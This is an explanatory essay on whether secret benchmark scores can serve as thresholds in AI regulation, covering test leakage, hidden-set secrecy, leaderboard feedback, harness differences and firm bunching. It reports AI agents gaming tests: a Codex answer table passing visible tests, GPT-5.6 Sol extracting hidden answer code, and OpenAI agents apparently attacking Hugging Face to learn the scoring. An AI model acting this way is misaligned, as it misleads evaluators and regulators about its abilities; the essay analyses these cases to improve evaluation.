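Three of Claude Code's programs passed every visible and hidden test by using shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. A few programs without such shortcuts failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. On the clearly specified problems, AI judges that read the code classified programs more accurately than the hidden tests did. Gabor and colleagues suggest that the hidden tests may have done badly because they covered too few situations.

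*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden tests to cover more realistic use. Its 30 tasks range from a small file reader to an operating system. The visible tests check each feature alone, while the hidden ones combine features that the instructions already require. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones. Among the runs with the largest gaps between visible and hidden scores, the gap grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, though size predicted the gap only roughly.

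One task required a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a computer. Codex first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. It later produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software running the agent kept the table because it selected candidates by their score on the visible tests.

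Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between scores on visible and hidden tests the "reward hacking gap". The term is too broad, because deliberate exploits were rare in the programs they examined. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed together, which can also happen to an honest programmer. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on a compiler task.

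They also found smaller gaps in stronger models, whereas the more capable models in ImpossibleBench generally cheated more. These results are compatible because a stronger model can solve more ordinary tasks honestly, but on an impossible task its extra skill can only help it cheat.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) looks more directly at the effect of training. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained with reinforcement learning, on the same tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6 per cent for V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero. That is strong evidence for this pair of models, but the survey advises against combining rates from different tests, which offer different opportunities for exploitation and define it differently.

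### How a hidden test becomes a training signal

A model can become fitted to a hidden test without ever seeing it. During training, engineers decide which saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, to keep, which mixture of data to use, and when to stop. If they base these choices on scores on the hidden test, the choices pass information from the test into the model.

In Gao's best-of-n experiment, choosing answers by an imperfect score did harm even though the model's weights never changed. Choosing a checkpoint is the same kind of selection, but among whole models instead of answers.

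The effect can build up slowly. Suppose that a model's true ability on the earlier test of 200 programs with security flaws is 55 per cent. An engineer tries 20 changes to the training data. None of them improves the model's ability, but each randomly alters its results on 10 of the 200 programs. The engineer keeps a change only if the hidden score goes up. After 20 such decisions, the expected score is about 62 per cent. Each decision looked sensible and added less than half a point on average, but together they raised the expected score above a threshold of 60 per cent.

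*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses the term "train-on-test" for choosing a checkpoint by its results on the evaluation questions. The researchers had only 100 prompts, so they repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, using one half to choose a checkpoint and the other to measure it.

The inflation may also be negligible. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of filters for harmful text, compared checkpoints chosen on separate data with the ones that did best on the test. Their scores differed by at most 1.9 points out of 100 across six tasks, and by less than one point on five of them. Someone who sees only the final score cannot tell whether choosing the checkpoint by its test result added less than one point or seven.

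### Separate sets for training, tuning and the final check

The usual remedy is to divide the material before the work begins.

| Set | What engineers do with it | How it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Adjust the weights | Directly |
| Tuning set, also called a validation or development set | Choose checkpoints, data and settings | Through the engineers' choices |
| Final test set | Measure the chosen model once | Not at all |

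A training run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) shows why engineers check a model on a tuning set. The model learned to write programs that software can prove correct. Its average reward on the training tasks reached 0.752 by the end of the run, but its average reward on the tuning tasks peaked at 0.581 at step 430 and then fell to 0.539. An engineer who watched only the training reward would have kept the last checkpoint, which was probably worse than the one from step 430.

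But 0.581 is probably a slight overestimate of the model's ability. The researchers measured the tuning score every five steps, so 0.581 was the best of at least 86 results. To get an unbiased estimate, they would need to test the model on tasks that played no part in choosing the checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers settle on a checkpoint before an independent evaluation.

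*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) strictly separated the 20,250 questions used to make choices from the 8,517 used for the final test. It fixed the final questions in a file and recorded the file's hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. A hash can prove that the questions stayed the same, but not that nobody looked at them.

Splitting questions into separate sets makes scores less precise, because each question can be used in only one set. If a tester splits 200 programs into two sets of 100, the standard error of the final score rises from 3.5 to 5 percentage points for a model with a true success rate of 55 per cent.

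Testing a model on new questions is not enough if the same flawed scorer marks both the training and test answers. *PragReST* (2026) chose checkpoints with new questions but used the same AI judge that had supplied the training rewards, so any weakness in the judge could have influenced both the training and the choice of checkpoint. The paper also measured the chosen model on outside benchmarks, where such a weakness would be more likely to show. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses a lenient scorer to supply the reward and a strict one only for auditing.

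### What a regulator can learn from a developer's score

A developer's own score is weak evidence of a model's ability if engineers used the test while developing the model. A regulator would need to know whether they used it for rewards or to choose checkpoints and data, and whether they changed the model after seeing the result. It is not enough for the developer to say that the questions were absent from the training data.

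OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added details about its tests of whether the model behaves as intended, including which tests it had built after training. Those tests cannot have shaped the model unless OpenAI later retrained it.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI also tested it on flaws from June to August 2026. Using recent flaws makes memorised answers much less likely, but it doesn't show whether engineers had tuned the model for this kind of task. OpenAI also built the new test itself.

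Access to a developer's training logs would not settle the matter, for the reason Moya and colleagues proved. The regulator would have to independently mark a sample of the answers that the scorer accepted. Even a small sample helps. If 20 of 100 randomly chosen answers are wrong, the true error rate among accepted answers is probably between 12 and 28 per cent.

If a company may submit successive versions of a model and the questions stay the same, the regulator's own test gradually becomes another tuning set.

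## How hidden test sets are kept, and what secrecy costs

A regulator can slow this process by keeping its questions secret, revealing little about each result, and replacing the questions before developers learn too much about them. These precautions are expensive and make it harder for outsiders to notice errors in the test.

FrontierMath and ARC-AGI illustrate most of the difficulties. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the multiple-choice benchmark ARC, is a series of puzzle tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small computer games without instructions.

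### Writing and checking the questions

Hidden questions have to be new, because a model may have trained on anything that was ever public. The ARC Prize Foundation set up its own studio to make the games for ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Software also plays each game at random to find levels that a player could win by luck. Random play may win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, though the studio is more lenient with introductory levels. Ten members of the public then try the game, and the Foundation considers it only if at least two of them finish every level.

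Testing questions on people is expensive. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people took part in 515 sessions for the benchmark. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task they solved. On these figures, they earned roughly $100,000 in total, and many of the tasks they tried never entered the benchmark.

The Foundation also used these results to balance its public and hidden sets, so that people's average accuracy on the two differed by at most one percentage point. If an AI system does much better on the public tasks, familiarity with them is a likely explanation, as it was for some models that scored higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k.

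Each question in a cyber test would probably cost more. An expert would have to find or plant a flaw in each of our 200 programs, and a second expert would have to find it without help. The automatic marking would have to accept every valid way of demonstrating the flaw.

### Sending questions to a developer's servers

The weights of most leading models stay on their developers' computers, so an outside tester has to send each question to the developer through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. The developer may keep a copy of the questions for billing, debugging or detecting misuse. An engineer could later find them in these records, or a data-collection program could add them to the next model's training data without anyone intending to cheat. The tester can't inspect the developer's systems to rule this out.

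The ARC Prize Foundation divides its questions into three sets according to who will receive them. In ARC-AGI-3 they are as follows.

| Set | Games | Who receives them | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Anyone | Shows what the test is like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Companies whose models the Foundation tests through an API | Official scores for frontier models |
| Fully private | 55 | A very small number of trusted partners | The Foundation's prize competition |

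Before testing a model on its semi-private set, the ARC Prize Foundation requires the company to agree not to store the questions. The Foundation calls the set only semi-private because some questions may still leak over time, according to its published testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*. Among commercial services, it tests only those with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that companies with many customers are under pressure to build models that work well in general. A regulator could not copy that rule, because it would exclude a small company that had cheaply built a dangerous model.

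The fully private set is safer because competitors hand in their systems and the organisers run them. Large developers are unlikely to hand over the weights of their best models, so the best-protected questions can't be used to test the models that a frontier law is about. As a compromise, a regulator with legal powers could require the developer to install its model in a sealed facility, where the developer's staff could not see the questions and the regulator's staff could not copy the weights.

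Zero data retention can conflict with other safety measures. In June 2026 Anthropic introduced a policy allowing it to keep all traffic to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its official tests on the model rather than expose its hidden questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that in September Anthropic announced an alternative for business customers, which it described as just as private as zero retention. A law requiring developers to keep records of how people use their models would create the same conflict unless it exempted official tests.

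A zero-data-retention rule can also change the score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle-solving system that scored 76.1 per cent on the public evaluation tasks, at about $20 per task, and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private ones, at about $39 per task. Land attributes some loss of accuracy and the change in cost to the rule, because it affected the part of the system that writes and runs code.

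Luck could explain the gap just as well. If a system solves 75 per cent of such tasks on average, its scores on two sets of 120 tasks would differ by more than three points over half the time, or somewhat less often if the sets are carefully balanced. The Foundation now accepts an outside submission for ARC-AGI-2 only if its public and semi-private scores are within three points, which is strict for sets of this size.

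Testers must also secure their tests against the models being tested. According to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, OpenAI agents undergoing a test in July 2026 attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test scored them.

### What repeated scores give away

Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 private tasks from ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organisers disclosed about 10,000 scores over that period. Competitors never saw the tasks, but they could see which changes to their systems raised the score. Chollet and colleagues consider this a substantial risk, although they did not measure how much it inflated the results.

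For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers use two sets of 120 hidden tasks, one for the scores that competitors see during the contest and the other for the final ranking. Separating them matters because there are so many entries. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 from 1,455 teams in a single year.

Kaggle, which hosts the competition, has long limited how often teams may submit and how precisely it reports their scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) calls such limits "poorly understood heuristics" and proposes a method with a mathematical guarantee. The organiser chooses a margin, for example five points, and records the best score announced so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than the margin, the organiser announces the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of five. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one.

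If the best announced score on our cyber test is 55 per cent, a submission that scores 58 gets the reply "55", and one that scores 61 gets "60". The engineer in the earlier example, who kept every small change that happened to raise the hidden score, would have learned almost nothing from these replies, because each change typically moved the score by about a point.

The Ladder works because it limits the number of different replies. With a margin of five points, the announced score can rise at most about 20 times, however many systems people submit. Blum and Hardt prove that, for k submissions and n questions, the error in the best announced score grows no faster than roughly (log k ÷ n)^(1/3). With ordinary rounding, the error can grow in proportion to √k. In their experiments, a deliberate attack badly distorted a leaderboard run on Kaggle's method but caused only a small bias under the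 Ladder. On real entries from a Kaggle competition, the two methods' results did not differ significantly.

The guarantee is weak for small tests. With a five-point margin and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 50,000 questions to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, that the announced score is within ten points of the true score. This is a worst-case figure. Scores from a test of 200 programs would usually be much more accurate than the worst case implies, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

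The Ladder also tracks only the best submission so far, so a weak model submitted after a strong one gets the strong model's score. This is a problem for a regulator, which has to classify each model. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant uses several accounts, the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company could use subsidiaries in the same way, so a limit on submissions should count affiliates together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

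If the regulator announces only whether a model has passed the threshold, each reply reveals less, but the information still accumulates over repeated replies. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) is about AI agents that modify themselves and repeatedly use one test to decide which changes to keep. Its method reveals only those decisions, and it sets the standard of proof by allowing for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. Ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible sequences, and in a simple version of the method, a regulator could divide a 5 per cent risk of error equally among them. A model would then have to score about 73 per cent on our test before the regulator could conclude that its true ability was above 60 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for a single decision on fresh questions. Each extra use of the questions therefore makes close cases harder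 to settle.

A test becomes unreliable sooner when its leaderboard gives detailed feedback. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, each made up of several tasks. The attacker submitted thousands of systems that chose at random between the answers of two existing models, then combined these systems by majority vote. When the leaderboard announced only new records in the overall score, the final system came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49 per cent of trials on average. This rose to 95 per cent when the leaderboard published the separate task scores of every system that no earlier one had beaten on every task.

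The attack needed 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, so even a generous limit on submissions would have stopped it. The paper leaves open how often ordinary development has a similar effect. The result still supports leaving separate skill scores out of the written reasons De Mooy wants companies to receive.

### Replacing and publishing old questions

Even a careful tester has to replace questions eventually. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. Between versions, it compares public and semi-private scores. If semi-private scores rise to match public ones, developers may have started to learn the hidden tasks.

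To interpret the gap, the Foundation has to know which set is harder, which is difficult to determine even after extensive trials. *ARC-AGI-3* described the public games as easier than the private ones. In its current testing policy, the Foundation treats the public games as harder than the semi-private ones and expects semi-private scores to be higher.

A tester can publish questions once it has stopped using them. Outsiders can then look for mistakes and check old decisions, but developers also get practice material for the next version of the test. If the questions reveal real software flaws, as they might in a cyber test, the tester would have to wait until the software's makers had fixed them.

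Testers can partly protect published files by putting a marker, a long random code, in every file of the test. Developers can then search their training data for the code and remove any file that contains it. A model that can complete the code from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on a marked file, though a model that can't may still have seen the questions. Markers take almost no effort to add and prevent many cases of accidental training on the test, but they work only if developers run the search. They also fail when someone copies a question without its marker, for example into an online discussion.

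A cryptographic commitment protects developers from a tester who might change the questions after seeing the results. Before the test, the tester calculates a short code, the hash described earlier, from the question file and publishes it. When the tester later releases the questions, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the questions have not changed. An outsider could guess the contents of a short or predictable file and check each guess against the hash, so the tester adds a long random number to the file before hashing it and reveals the number at the end. The NSA could publish a hash of its classified test without revealing any of the tasks, but the hash would prove nothing until the agency showed the questions to someone else, such as a judge.

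Neither method helps once the questions have leaked, and the tester then needs new ones. These may be easier or harder, so a threshold of 60 per cent can mean something different each year. To keep the threshold consistent, the tester has to give some models both the old and new questions and adjust the scale, as Epoch does for its index.

Another approach is to ask questions that nobody can yet answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The questions are public, but there is no answer key that could leak or contain errors. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 per cent.

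These questions get used up too. By the end of October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI. All the solutions came after June 2026, the latest training cutoff of any model Epoch had tested, so those models could not have trained on them, but future models may. An equivalent cyber test would ask models to find unknown flaws in software that people are using. The models could not have memorised the answers, but every success would give the tester a working method of attack.

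### FrontierMath's owner and its errors

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original math problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. OpenAI had commissioned its 300 core problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the problems and can read the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still completing at the time. Epoch may test any company's model and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

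Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems did not know that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch's contract prevented it from naming OpenAI without permission. It received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, with a record score on the benchmark. The extent of OpenAI's access became public in January 2025. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune newsletter, reported on the criticism that followed.

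*FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* quotes Epoch's Besiroglu as saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. OpenAI may well have kept to the agreement, but outsiders could not check. Without breaking it, engineers who could read the problems might also have written similar ones to train on, or used the benchmark to choose between checkpoints. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems it was holding back.

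The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that even the 50 held-back questions would not settle the matter, because OpenAI would own them too. He wanted the model tested on problems that nobody at the company had seen in advance. OpenAI would receive the questions anyway whenever Epoch tested its models through an API. But a company that has them beforehand can pay mathematicians to solve them, and OpenAI could easily afford this for 50 problems that take a few hours or days each.

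The held-back set was also small, at 50 problems. A model that scored 30 per cent on the other 250 would have to score about 14 points lower on these 50 before luck became an unlikely explanation. The set could therefore reveal greatly inflated scores, but not the differences of a few points that decide close cases.

The second problem, errors in the questions and answers, took longer to emerge. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7 per cent of the problems had serious errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2 per cent. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June.

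Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final count of errors in FrontierMath, which had by then grown to 350 problems, including 50 exceptionally hard ones known as Tier 4. Epoch found errors in 147 problems, or 42 per cent, of which it corrected 135 and removed 12. Scores rose across the board after the correction, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to Epoch posts relayed by Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

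The errors also cast doubt on earlier conclusions about what models could do. In October 2025 Epoch found that models had solved 57 per cent of the private problems below Tier 4 at least once, and guessed that further attempts would raise the figure to no more than 70 per cent. Of the remaining 30 per cent, it attributed 10 percentage points to possible errors and concluded that the other 20 were probably too hard for the models of the time. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors could account for the whole 30 per cent.

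Flawed problems would also have distorted a legal threshold. Suppose a law had covered every model that scored at least 60 per cent on the original FrontierMath, and that a third of the problems were impossible to get right. A model that solved 85 per cent of the sound problems would have scored about 57 per cent, so the law would not have covered it.

Secrecy probably helped the errors persist. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems, so most mathematicians could not work through the rest and report mistakes. OpenAI could read most of the questions and solutions, but one company's access is a poor substitute for scrutiny by many people with different interests. Publishing problems doesn't guarantee that anyone will check them, however. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified were public, and many were still faulty when OpenAI published its audit in 2026. But because those tasks were public,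 outsiders could check OpenAI's findings against them.

A tester could catch many such errors by having a second expert solve every problem without seeing the answer, as was done for GSM1k, a test of school arithmetic. But if each FrontierMath problem took a working day, 350 problems would take one person well over a year, and few people could solve the hardest ones. AI models can now help, but on a very hard test they may not be able to find the mistakes until they are close to solving the problems.

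### How much to keep secret

A completely open test is the easiest kind to check and to prepare for. The ARC Prize Foundation published a program that gets a perfect score on all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games by replaying human players' moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results from AI agents on the same games. The paper presents these results only as evidence about the public set, because companies released two of the models after the games became public and may have trained them on related material.

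When a test set is completely secret, outsiders have to trust the tester. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that other researchers can't reproduce results from a hidden set. A company choosing a software supplier can tolerate this because it can try several products itself. Relying on trust is much harder to defend when a government uses the result to impose duties on a developer, as it could with the classified federal test.

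A tester can publish its methods and still keep its questions secret. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes its testing code and model settings, names its donors, and has three outside academics review its procedures. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark of whether models stick to the documents they are given, goes further and publishes half its questions. Researchers can study those questions, and a much higher score on them than on the secret half suggests that a model has trained on them.

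This middle course suits a regulator best. In FrontierMath's case, publishing the methods would have revealed who owned the questions and who could read them, but it would not have exposed a wrong answer in the key. To catch such errors, a regulator also needs reviewers who can read the secret questions under a duty of confidentiality and who are independent of both the developers and the people who wrote the test. The research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposes as assessors could do this for the federal test, although they would still depend on the government for money.

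Keeping a test set secret doesn't prevent developers from training on the same kind of task. A developer can have a model invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, then use a program to check the solutions and train on the correct ones. Millions of repetitions can cover most kinds of puzzle that the hidden set is likely to contain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

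Its evidence includes an answer from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. The Foundation's prompt did not mention ARC-AGI or explain the numbers, but the model named the right colours in its written reasoning. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material. The answer does not show that any hidden task had leaked, since the public tasks use the same numbers.

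For ARC-AGI-3, the Foundation made the private games unlike the public ones so that practising on imitations of the public games would help less. This makes a gap between public and private scores harder to interpret, because it may only reflect the difference in design.

Keeping a test secret doesn't help if its questions measure the wrong thing. The best entry in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition solved 20 per cent of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible rules. Chollet and colleagues concluded that nearly half the tasks might reward computing power more than the reasoning they had hoped to measure.

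Secrecy also does not stop models from improving until a test is too easy. The leading models scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games in March 2026, and by September GPT-6 Astra had almost reached the maximum with one of the Foundation's two harnesses. When every leading model gets nearly every question right, a rule based on rank needs a harder test. A rule with a fixed threshold is less affected, because the old test can still show that a model has reached the level of ability that worried the legislature.

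## Whether a test score can decide who is regulated

Suppose a regulator has solved these problems. Its 200 programs with security flaws are new and secret, the marking is correct, and the developer wants an accurate result. If the law covers any model that finds at least 60 per cent of the flaws, the regulator will still put some models on the wrong side of the threshold, because the 200 programs are only a sample of the software that matters.

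### Honest scores near the threshold

If the law covers models that score at least 60 per cent on a test, a model with a true ability of 57 per cent will reach that score by luck about one time in five. A model with a true ability of 63 per cent, which the law should cover, will fall short almost as often.

A longer test makes both mistakes rarer. To keep the chance of wrongly including a model down to 5 per cent, the regulator needs n questions:

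n = (1.645 ÷ m)² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's true ability and m is its distance from the threshold. Luck raises a score by more than 1.645 standard errors only 5 per cent of the time. For the model at 57 per cent, p is 0.57 and m is 0.03, so the regulator needs about 740 questions. For a model at 59 per cent, it needs about 6,500. A model at exactly 60 per cent has a roughly even chance of scoring above or below the threshold, however long the test is.

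This kind of error does limited damage. If 40 models had true abilities spread evenly between 40 and 80 per cent, the 200-question test would misclassify about three of them, and those three would be on average only about two points from the threshold. A model at 58 per cent is nearly as dangerous as one at 60, so including it does little harm to the purpose of the law. Companies have a stronger complaint, because two with equally capable models could have very different duties.

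Errors in the testing method can be much larger, and they can affect models nowhere near the threshold.

### One model under two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores on the same semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward the notes a model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Testers can also set how much reasoning the model does before each move.

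| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 points, more than ten times the standard error of our 200-question test. If a law set a threshold of 60 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and named the Standard harness, it would cover Astra at maximum effort but not at the next setting down. If it named the other harness, it would cover Astra at every setting. More effort does not reliably raise the score. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

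OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

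OpenAI sells the model and gains from a higher score, but its argument is good. It uses both settings in its own products, so the higher score is closer to what a customer or a criminal would get. ARC Prize agrees that this is worth measuring and now reports both results. It keeps the Standard harness because a shared interface makes it easier to compare companies.

A fixed threshold for a dangerous ability should use the strongest harness that an attacker could plausibly have. A rule based on rank needs comparable conditions for every model, which is easy to overlook. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, describes how news coverage, including TNW's own launch story, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra's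 lead was 55 points instead of 92.

### How to count a model that cheats

The tester also has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

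METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR left those attempts out, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Chance added much more uncertainty, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 5 to 40 hours for the lowest estimate and 13 to 11,400 hours for the middle one. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

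A law that covered models with a time horizon of at least 24 hours would not cover Sol under METR's usual method but would under the other two. None of the three is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success overestimates one that could not. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. The choice would be even harder in a cyber test, because finding a hidden answer file may take the kind of skill the legislature is worried about.

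The best solution is to close the loophole and run the task again, but testers usually have little time before a release. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. That approach was sensible, but a law with only a numerical threshold would not have allowed it.

### Tests that become too easy

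METR's test was also running out of hard tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the test's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer. If a model can complete half of such tasks, its score on five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points.

Mathematics tests have the same problem. Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's exceptionally hard Tier 4 in July 2025, and fourteen months later OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98 per cent on it. If a US agency had started writing Tier 4 into a regulation when the test launched, it might not have finished before that announcement.

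Small differences in score can hide large differences in ability once a test is saturated. Suppose one model solves 98 per cent of the tasks in a field and another solves 99. The weaker model fails twice as often, which matters in a long attack where a single failure could end the attempt. On a 200-question test, though, the weaker model will do at least as well as the stronger one about 27 per cent of the time. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by choosing a test on which models near the threshold get about half the questions right.

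*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that saturation and contamination make benchmarks an unreliable basis for regulation, and cites the EU's AI Act as one example. The criticism applies to the Act's capability test, but much less to its compute threshold, which needs no benchmark. More practically, Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to have a way to change both what a threshold measures and where it is set.

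### When a low score is worth money

OpenAI also advertises Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 and the cyber test ExploitBench in its announcement. High scores attract customers, but they would also bring audits and delays if a law attached duties to them. A company might still accept those duties to win sales when customers value the skill, as they do with programming. It has no such reason to show off a skill few customers want, such as planning a biological attack.

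No AI law has yet used a test score as a threshold for long enough to show how companies would respond, but laws with other kinds of threshold have been in place long enough. In France, a company with 50 or more employees has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with its staff and file detailed monthly reports on their contracts. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found many more companies with 49 employees than with 50. Companies also tended to stay at that size, as 12 per cent of companies had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4 per cent at 47. They estimated that the rules cost companies as much as a 2.3 per cent tax on labour would.

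That study mainly used the employee numbers companies gave on their tax returns. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, recalculated the numbers from payroll records, and the cluster at 49 disappeared. The share of companies that reported too few employees jumped at the threshold from about 50 to 70 per cent. Companies with 50 employees tended to leave out one, and those with 51 tended to leave out two. Many had apparently changed the number they reported rather than the number they employed.

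The two groups disagree about how much companies really limited their hiring. Garicano and colleagues also found a weaker cluster in some payroll figures, and similar costs whichever data they used. But both groups found the clearest cluster in the figure that companies supplied themselves on their tax returns. A wrong number there brought no tax penalty, whereas errors in the payroll declaration could bring heavy fines. Companies that declared fewer than 50 workers also often avoided the duty to have a works council. The share of companies with one jumped from about 25 to 60 per cent when the *declared* workforce passed 49.

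American evidence is mixed. Some disclosure and governance rules for listed companies begin at a certain public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, found significant clustering of companies around several of these thresholds. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found only modest clustering at the $75 million threshold after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on company accounts, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. The paper casts doubt on whether the duties were very expensive, but notes that managing the public float is itself costly, which would also discourage companies from trying.

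AI developers would therefore not necessarily cluster below a threshold. Whether they did would depend on how much the duties cost and how easily a company could change its score. A score is probably easier to change than a share price, and a delayed release could cost a leading developer far more than a works council costs a French manufacturer.

Companies may also change the product itself. Some fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier vehicles, and *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that vehicles became heavier in response. A badly chosen AI benchmark could similarly lead developers to weaken harmless abilities just because they raise the score.

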